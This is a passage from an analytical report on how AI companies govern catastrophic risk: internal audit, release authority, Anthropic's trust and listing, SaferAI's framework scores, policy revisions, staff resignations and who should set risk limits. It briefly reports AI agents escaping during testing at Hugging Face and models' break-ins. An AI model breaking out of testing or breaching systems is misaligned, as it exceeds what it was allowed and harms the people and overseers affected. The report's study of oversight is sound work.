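| The model | Do the tests show what it can really do? Do the filters hold against determined attackers? | Quickly, as new models and jailbreaks appear |
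| The systems around it | Does monitoring record everything it should? Who can get at the weights? | More slowly |
| Governance | Do concerns reach the board? Can someone override a halt? | Slowest |

Auditing the model is the most direct check on its dangers, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release, and outside testers already do some of it. An AI company starting an internal audit function should probably begin with the systems around the model, which fewer people check and where ordinary computer auditors have useful skills. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters was a fault in those systems, and an auditor could have found it by comparing the list of all traffic with the list of filtered traffic.

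Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. More frequent audits take time from the safety staff who are preparing the next release. A company could audit its governance once a year, its monitoring every quarter, and a model whenever it crosses a threshold.

The auditors also need access to secrets that thieves would want. In-house auditors pose less of a security risk than an outside firm, but their careers depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and controls how much each can see.

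Even a well-designed audit function can fail. Senior managers can win the auditors over, the auditors may lack the skill to spot a flawed test, and in other industries they have often arrived too late. An audit function that management has won over is arguably worse than none, because the board will trust what the auditors tell it.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice contains a version of the three lines. Companies that sign it must assign four kinds of responsibility for the most severe risks: oversight by the board, ownership of the risk by the managers in charge of the work that creates it, support and monitoring, and assurance that the whole process works. The Code suggests a chief risk officer for support and monitoring, and bars whoever has overall charge of that role from also running research or product development. Gomez and colleagues explain that the company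 must report the results of its assurance work to the board or an equivalent body, but can choose who does the work. Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for all four responsibilities.

The Code also calls for a healthy risk culture, meaning habits that lead people to notice risks, speak about them and act on them. Signs of such a culture include leaders who treat the safety framework as important, staff who can challenge decisions, pay that doesn't reward excessive risk, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Companies can measure these signs at least roughly. For example, if 90% of staff know how to report a safety problem but only 40% think anything would happen if they did, the company has a poor risk culture even though its reporting channel works.

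Companies were far from this standard when *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on the governance described in their published policies. The median score was 20%. None had a central function coordinating all its AI risk management, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Only G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had a formal risk committee. NVIDIA scored highest for building awareness of risk into daily work, at 75%. The scores are based on what companies put in writing, so their actual practices may have been better or worse.

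### Who can stop a release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have people who review safety and others who can overrule them.

| Company | Who reviews the risk | Who normally decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and safety teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of whose members a separate trust elects |
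| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints | The Safety and Security Committee and the board |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Google's governance bodies | Google's and Alphabet's senior management, and Alphabet's board |

OpenAI has the clearest division of responsibility on paper. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a deputy makes the decision and can reject the advice or decide without waiting for it, so the group can't block a release.

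Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The agreement gives people outside management a veto, and state officials can hold OpenAI to it. The veto may not be permanent, though. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should it interfere with a stock market listing.

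Google DeepMind is harder to assess because it is part of a much larger company. In February 2025 it named three bodies that could approve its plan for a model that reached an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not say which would prevail if they disagreed. Its parent company, Alphabet, has an internal audit department, which most AI laboratories lack. But Schuett found that audit teams at large technology companies often neglect the risks AI poses to society.

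Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is mainly responsible for making sure the company follows its safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no comparable dedicated post at the other eleven companies, but could not determine whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is also chief science officer. It helps that a founder is hard to ignore, but someone who helps lead the research is badly placed to challenge it. A co-founder with billions of dollars in shares also has the same conflict of interest as the chief executive. The EU Code does not allow the person in its monitoring role to also lead research, though Anthropic could give that role to somebody else.

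In practice, a chief executive who wants to delay a model can usually do so. Anthropic's chief executive used an essay to announce the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported in November. The other bodies matter most when the chief executive wants to release a model.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The Trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It now elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

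The Trust's directors have a four-to-three majority, so if one of them sides with the three whom the founders elect, the founders' side wins. The Trust can remove that director, but probably not before an urgent release.

The trustees have little direct power over models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's safety policy gives them some influence. The Trust must approve certain decisions that rest on a comparison with rivals, and the company must brief the trustees regularly. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes. But Anthropic can rewrite this policy, whereas the trustees' right to elect directors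 comes from the company's charter.

The trustees would also need help to judge a technical dispute. According to Lichtenberg, the four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That description is fair, and it makes the right to request an outside review more valuable, because trustees who can't evaluate a test of sabotage themselves can ask someone who can.

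### What Anthropic's public listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public investors gained almost no control over Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. Those matters include the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose.

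The founders can lose the special share's votes in two ways. If they can't reach a majority on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, as Lichtenberg explains. Investors would have the most influence when the founders were divided, perhaps over whether to slow down. The share also lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors, and the Trust would keep its four.

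The people who can overrule the Trust seem to have changed too. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, had long complained that shareholders could apparently overrule the Trust under terms Anthropic had not published. As late as June 2026, Fortune described a legal paper that said a supermajority of investors could end it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the founders and employees together can now overrule it. This protects the Trust from outside investors, but much less from the people whose decisions it is supposed to check. Employees might refuse to help the founders weaken it, since many joined because of the company's mission, but they also have a financial interest as shareholders.

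Anthropic also faces financial pressure that doesn't depend on votes. Its founders and staff now see the value of their shares every day, and it has to report its results every quarter. Their letter to investors, which Vonk summarises, reserves the right to move more slowly for the sake of safety, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. The company has already used that right once, when it paused releases 11 days after trading began. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, which could leave investors surprised and angry if a longer pause became necessary.

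Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic describes this as latitude for the board. It lets directors resist pressure to put profit first but doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the board for failing to strike the balance, which excludes members of the public, such as those who might die in an epidemic.

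A stock listing does not guarantee better internal checks either. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, proposed the same rule in 2013 but withdrew it. Internal auditors at listed companies spend much of their time on financial reporting, so Anthropic would have to ask them to examine its safety work as well.

### What banks' experience suggests

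The three lines model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk, though there is some evidence on internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample is small, and the perceived fall in risk may not be real.

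Economists know more about chief risk officers because banks publish a lot about them. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at large American banks. The index covered whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board, rather than to the chief executive, had better returns in the crisis.

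These findings support giving a risk officer high rank and a direct line to the board, but they don't prove that either made the banks safer. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer. The studies also measure banks' own losses, which banks have a strong interest in avoiding. An AI company's owners have less reason to avoid a disaster that mostly hurts other people.

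However, the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin followed 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky financial derivatives. They suggest that other managers felt free to take more risk once somebody else had the job of watching it. Both findings could hold if appointing a risk officer reduces risk-taking only when the officer has real authority, and otherwise encourages it. If so, a company that appoints a head of AI safety with no power over releases could end up less safe than before.

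### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had engineers, safety reviewers and a board with an audit committee, so it had at least a rough version of the three lines of defense.

A US House committee's investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, completed in 2020, shows how safety checks inside a company can fail. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to unexpected activation of the plane's flight-control software within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated some of its safety checks to Boeing employees, who were supposed to challenge the company even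 though it set their pay and career prospects. Several of them knew of the simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the regulator. In an internal 2016 survey of employees who did this delegated work, 39% of respondents said they saw potential for undue pressure.

The board was no better informed. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue the directors, because the facts they alleged suggested that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss it and had no system for hearing about safety problems. Management told the directors about production schedules and costs. The directors had the authority to stop the aircraft after the first crash, but they largely relied on management's assurances that it was safe.

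Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019, but this was not enough to change what happened on the factory floor. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing. The following month, experts appointed by the regulator found a disconnect between senior management and other staff on safety culture.

### Telling whether a structure works

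An organisation chart can't show whether a risk officer would win an argument with a chief executive. A company's record is better evidence, and it could publish much of this without revealing secrets:

- how often the risk function objected to a release, and how often the release changed as a result
- how many days passed between a serious audit finding and a repair
- how much testing time the safety teams asked for, and how much they got
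- whether anyone's pay suffered because they delayed a launch

If the risk function has never changed a release, either every model was safe or the company ignored its advice, and outsiders should want to know which. Many objections don't prove that the risk function is effective either, since they may be trivial.

A company can also test whether the people who sign off on a release catch errors. SaferAI checked one of its expert reviewers by putting false figures in the estimates it sent. A board could ask internal audit to do the same by putting a serious error in a practice release file, such as a filter test that left out half the traffic, and seeing how far the file gets. If it reaches the chief executive with every signature in place, the company has found a flaw in its review process before relying on that process for a real release.

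## What outside scrutiny has found

Risk officers and internal auditors depend on their company for their jobs, however well it protects them. Outsiders can check the company's work in four main ways.

| Method | What the outsider can see | Who pays | How independence can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review of a risk report | The report, including parts the public can't read | The company or the reviewer's donors | The reviewer hopes to be invited back |
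| Evaluators placed inside the company | Much of what an employee sees | The company, donors or a government | The evaluators befriend the staff, and the company can end their access |
| Published ratings | Mostly public documents | The rater's donors or customers | The rater also advises the companies or campaigns about them |
| Whistleblowing | Whatever the person saw at work | The whistleblower, in lost pay and legal costs | Shares or a contract reward silence |

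Under its current policy, Anthropic must arrange an external review if a risk report covers a model past the policy's automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers have 30 days to comment on the report's reasoning, risk ratings and redactions. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

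Under the same policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board, and reviewers may receive it a week after the board does. The reviewers could therefore be commenting on a decision the company has already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

Anthropic's policy bars reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close relationships with its staff. Their revenue should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, but a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI companies could arguably satisfy that wording. The policy doesn't specify who pays for the review. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it followed its own procedures, but a company could pass such a check even if its procedures were bad.

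Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei called on all AI companies to admit them in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators can look for information that a company left out of its risk report, which someone who only reads the report can't do.

Evaluators embedded in a company may start to think like the people around them or hesitate to upset the company, as Boeing's in-house safety delegates may have done. They would be harder to influence if they were paid by someone other than the company, served fixed terms, and could publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

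### SaferAI's ratings of twelve frameworks

Ratings need no cooperation from the companies. At SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published policies on 65 criteria, which they based on the process that Campos and colleagues had proposed. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- risk identification, which covers known dangers, unknown ones and risk models
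- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers risk tolerance and thresholds
- risk treatment, which covers safeguards and monitoring
- risk governance, which covers decisions, oversight, audit and openness

A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. The researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important, then counted each dimension as a quarter of the total. Anthropic's overall score, for instance, is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or 34%.

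| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
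| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising a company's score on one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to its total. Three such changes of judgement in OpenAI's favour would put it ahead of Anthropic.

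SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous. They also graded companies against a standard that their own organisation helped develop. A company that manages risk well in some other way could score badly.

The weakest areas include some of the most basic parts of risk management.

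| Area | Highest score | What the frameworks lack |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a risk tolerance | 22% (Meta) | A maximum probability for a stated severity |
| Finding unknown kinds of risk | 10% | A process for discovering dangers outside the usual list |
| Numerical targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% | A measurable limit, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks |
| Measures against loss of control | 30% (OpenAI) | Concrete measures instead of plans for research |
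| Publication of outside evaluations | 0% | A promise not to interfere with what evaluators write |

xAI defines its risk tolerance by severity, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but doesn't state what probability it would accept. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the probability or the severity. No company sought public input on its risk tolerance. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on finding unknown risks, although OpenAI's first framework had included a dedicated workstream for this.

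A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Some of those practices come from companies that few people think of as leaders in AI safety. Amazon describes its protections against theft in the most detail, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. However, a company without dangerous models gives up little by promising to restrict them.

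The gap between the median and the best practice is largest for governance, at 55 percentage points, and smallest for risk analysis, at 11. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve governance by adopting what banks and nuclear operators already do, but that good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. The claim about governance is convincing. The claim about risk analysis is less so, because its 28% ceiling is probably too low. That figure equals OpenAI's score, even though Meta, G42 and Google DeepMind each scored higher than OpenAI on some risk analysis criteria. A company that combined the best practices of all four should score above 28%, which would raise its total above 51%.

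Because the scores cover only written policies, a company that breaks its promises can still score well. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the document on test results it had promised in its framework. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even one set far too high to prevent harm.

### Frameworks that have changed since

Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version in August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so. The final version omitted the draft's capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

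Google DeepMind's September 2025 version removed a numerical example (twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress) from its threshold for AI research. It also replaced the names of the three councils that could approve its plans with "appropriate governance function". Neither company explained its changes in a public log.

Google DeepMind has since revised its framework again. For some dangers, version 3.1 adds a tracked level below each critical one, which addresses SaferAI's criticism that the framework had only one level. Anthropic's score is the most out of date, because it is for version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. The current version would probably lose points on commitments to halt development, where Anthropic had shared the top score of 50%. But it would gain some for outside evaluation, because reviewers are now free to publish their criticisms. Every company had scored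 zero in that category.

### Why the Future of Life Institute ranks companies differently

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks, including companies' safety research and the documents they publish with their models. The edition that Stelling and colleagues compare with their study has 33 indicators in six domains. SaferAI examines only frameworks, but in greater detail, and it includes smaller developers.

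The order of two companies can depend on how wide a range of practices a rating covers. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch, which both count a wider range of practices, put Google DeepMind higher. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's framework describes specific ways in which its models could cause a catastrophe and how Meta would monitor the models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", but a broader index also credits the company's other safety work.

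SaferAI's scores are therefore more useful for finding out what a company has promised, and the institute's grades for judging a company's safety work as a whole. Neither measures how likely a company's models are to cause a disaster. The institute also campaigns, and in November it publicly condemned Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. Its grades may still be right, but its campaigning is a good reason to read the evidence behind them.

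### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to version 3.4

Ratings describe a single moment, while Anthropic's change log covers almost three years of changes to one policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

| Version | Added or tightened | Dropped or loosened |
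|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | The original commitment, with safety levels and tests every three months | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI research, reports on capabilities and safeguards, more outside advice | Fixed testing methods and detailed lists of safeguards; the testing interval doubled |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes, two separate levels for AI research | A promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
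| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, outside reviews | The promise to pause whatever rivals do |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it | |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | The Trust's power to request outside reviews and approve reviewers | |
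| 3.3, May 2026 | Weapons as harmful as COVID-19 now count, where before they had to be far worse | Substantial help to weapons experts may no longer count |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A duty to disclose that a passage has been redacted | A narrower threshold for automated research; fewer staff see the full risk report |

Up to 2025, Anthropic mostly replaced exact rules with general ones, usually because it had found the exact ones impractical. In 2026 it gave up its main promise about what it would do and took on many more duties to explain itself. In each risk report, Anthropic must now state whether the benefits justify the risks and describe any safeguard it changed or failed to maintain. The roadmap's goals are public, but Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments".

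The last change in the table limits who at Anthropic can read the unredacted report. Before July, everyone with ordinary clearance could read it. The company now has to show it to at least 200 employees, and gives other cleared staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic wanted to protect very sensitive information as it grew, which is reasonable. But it also relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare that version with the unredacted report.

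*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine complaints that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made in October. He objects that the third version of Anthropic's framework abandoned the promise to slow down or stop when the company can't show that its models are safe enough. He also says that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on internal deployment. Other complaints concern its spending on faster AI research, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a letter to Congress that blamed its models' break-ins on a misconfigured test.

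In a long public reply, Amodei defended both policy changes as necessary for flexibility, called the spending ordinary business, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and some other matters better. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its strict biological filters, the delay of Mythos, its support for California's SB 53 and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

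Amodei bases this defence on a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that if Anthropic shows a safety practice works, competitors will copy it to attract staff and customers, and will do so faster if Anthropic is one of the leading companies. When new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

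The evidence for this race is mixed. Several other companies published frameworks after Anthropic did, though the Seoul commitments also gave them a reason to. More than two years after Anthropic's first policy, the median framework still scored 18%, and xAI and Google DeepMind had recently loosened theirs.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but it doesn't replace the old promise to pause. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, without naming a test result that would convince him. Anthropic deserves credit for explaining the February change at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with unexplained changes elsewhere. Outsiders can use the explanation to challenge the decision, but it gives them no power over future changes.

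### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts announcing his resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

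According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone. He left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*), which makes a financial motive unlikely.

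Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune carried. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct about the danger. Speaking for himself, he said that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The "low" rating in Anthropic's August risk report covers present models, and Hubinger was writing about much stronger ones, so the two statements are consistent.

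David Robinson left OpenAI less than a month later. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI improves its safeguards by trial and error. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. His main example was the break-in at Hugging Face.

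Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI replied it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

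That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. This is evidence that OpenAI doesn't release everything it builds. But it doesn't fully answer Robinson, because the Hugging Face agents escaped during testing, and deciding not to launch a model can't prevent an accident at that stage.

### The evidence to Parliament

On 13 October, a committee of the UK House of Commons questioned former insiders and then the companies. The witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, but neither Coxon nor Robinson. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, reports that one former OpenAI researcher told the committee about an Anthropic employee who saw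 a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. This is weak evidence of the risk itself, because it is a second-hand account of one person's opinion.

The committee put the former employees' testimony to representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its chair, Liam Byrne, afterwards complained of "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", quoted in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in how Britain regulates AI. The first is the lack of a definition of harms and acceptable risks, and another is the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

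### How much weight the testimony can bear

People who resign in public are not a representative sample of a company's staff. Suppose two companies have 4,000 employees each. At the first, 40 people think the company is reckless, and one of them resigns publicly. At the second, 2,000 people think so, but all except one stay quiet because they fear losing their shares. The public sees one resignation at each company and can't tell where concern is more widespread. The people who stay are unrepresentative too, because anyone who finds the work indefensible is more likely to have left.

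The details of the testimony are therefore more useful than the number of people who give it. Robinson's criticism is credible because he wrote the safety reports and OpenAI has confirmed the incident he relies on. His wider claim that the culture is broken is harder to check. SaferAI gives OpenAI its second-highest overall score, but 10% or less for building awareness of risk into daily work, so its ratings conflict with Robinson's claim less than they seem to. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence is stronger evidence than Coxon's general warning, because Hubinger still works there and has little to gain from saying it.

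Staff can also raise concerns without resigning. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of breaches of its policy, promises to protect those who report, and updates its board on the reports quarterly. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. SaferAI gave Anthropic 90% for such protections and OpenAI 25%, because OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't rule out retaliation. These channels help only if staff trust them, and a lack of reports may mean either that a company has no problems or that its employees are afraid to report them.

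An embedded evaluator could find out which by interviewing randomly chosen staff, including some who had left in the past year, and promising them confidentiality. If half of 200 people said that managers had ignored a safety concern they raised, the true share would almost certainly be between 40% and 60%. Such a survey would be far better evidence of a company's culture than a few resignations, and the evaluator could publish the result without revealing anything about the company's models.

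## Who has the authority to set the limit, and what the law now requires

Outside reviewers who check whether a company stays within its risk limit can't settle whether the company had any right to choose that limit for everyone else.

### The argument against letting companies choose

People who use a model have agreed to its terms, but most of those who would die in an epidemic it helped cause have agreed to nothing and get no share of the revenue. A company couldn't ask eight billion people for permission, and requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block any technology. Democracies usually leave decisions about such risks to an elected government, because voters can remove it.

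The company also has a conflict of interest, which does more damage when the company sets a limit than when it applies one, because a biased limit affects every model the company checks against it, rather than just the one being considered for release.

Companies that set their own limits will also set different ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer accepts a 100-in-a-million chance of disaster each year and another accepts 1 in a million. The public then faces a total chance of about 101 in a million, 99% of it from the first developer. If the second developer halved its limit, the total would fall by only about 0.5%. The least careful company largely determines how much risk everyone faces, and only a common rule can change that.

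### Whether governments would do better

Governments know less about AI than the companies do. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes California's AI safety law as relying on companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the relevant expertise. That expertise is a good reason to let companies estimate risks and build safeguards, but a poor one to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, because someone can know how a model works without knowing how many deaths a faster cure is worth. At Canvey Island, ministers judged whether the remaining risk was tolerable, although they could not have calculated it themselves.

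Legislation is also slow. California's law took effect a year after legislators introduced it in January 2025, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. But a limit on risk, such as 5 in a million per year, can stay the same while models change. Rules about tests and capabilities go out of date much faster, so legislators could set the limit and leave a regulator to update the tests.

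Regulators may also come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. In 2026 Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the AI minister in a letter that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Carnegie project shows how small the pool of experts is. By the time its work was published, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. None of this is evidence of misconduct, but governments that need AI experts will often have to hire them from the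 industry or lose them to it.

Governments might also set limits for political reasons, loosening them to overtake a rival country or tightening them to punish a company they dislike. A government answers only to its own voters, so a limit chosen in Washington would still expose people in Lagos, who have no vote there, to risk.

These objections to governments setting the limit are serious, but most of them apply to companies too, and usually more strongly. People in Lagos, for example, can't vote out an AI company's chief executive any more than they can vote out a foreign government. The objections are better reasons to restrict how a government sets the limit than to deny it the authority. It could be required to publish its reasons, for example, and its advisers could be barred from holding shares in AI companies.

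### A survey of experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covers who should set thresholds, among other questions. Of the 379 experts invited in the autumn of 2024, 166 took part. They rated each of 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set the thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
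| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement in the last row got the lowest score of the 98. The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under them (1.44). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

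Voters couldn't remove the panel that the experts prefer, and companies would have seats on it. A panel that only recommended a limit to an elected government would keep most of the advantages, and voters could hold the government accountable for the decision.

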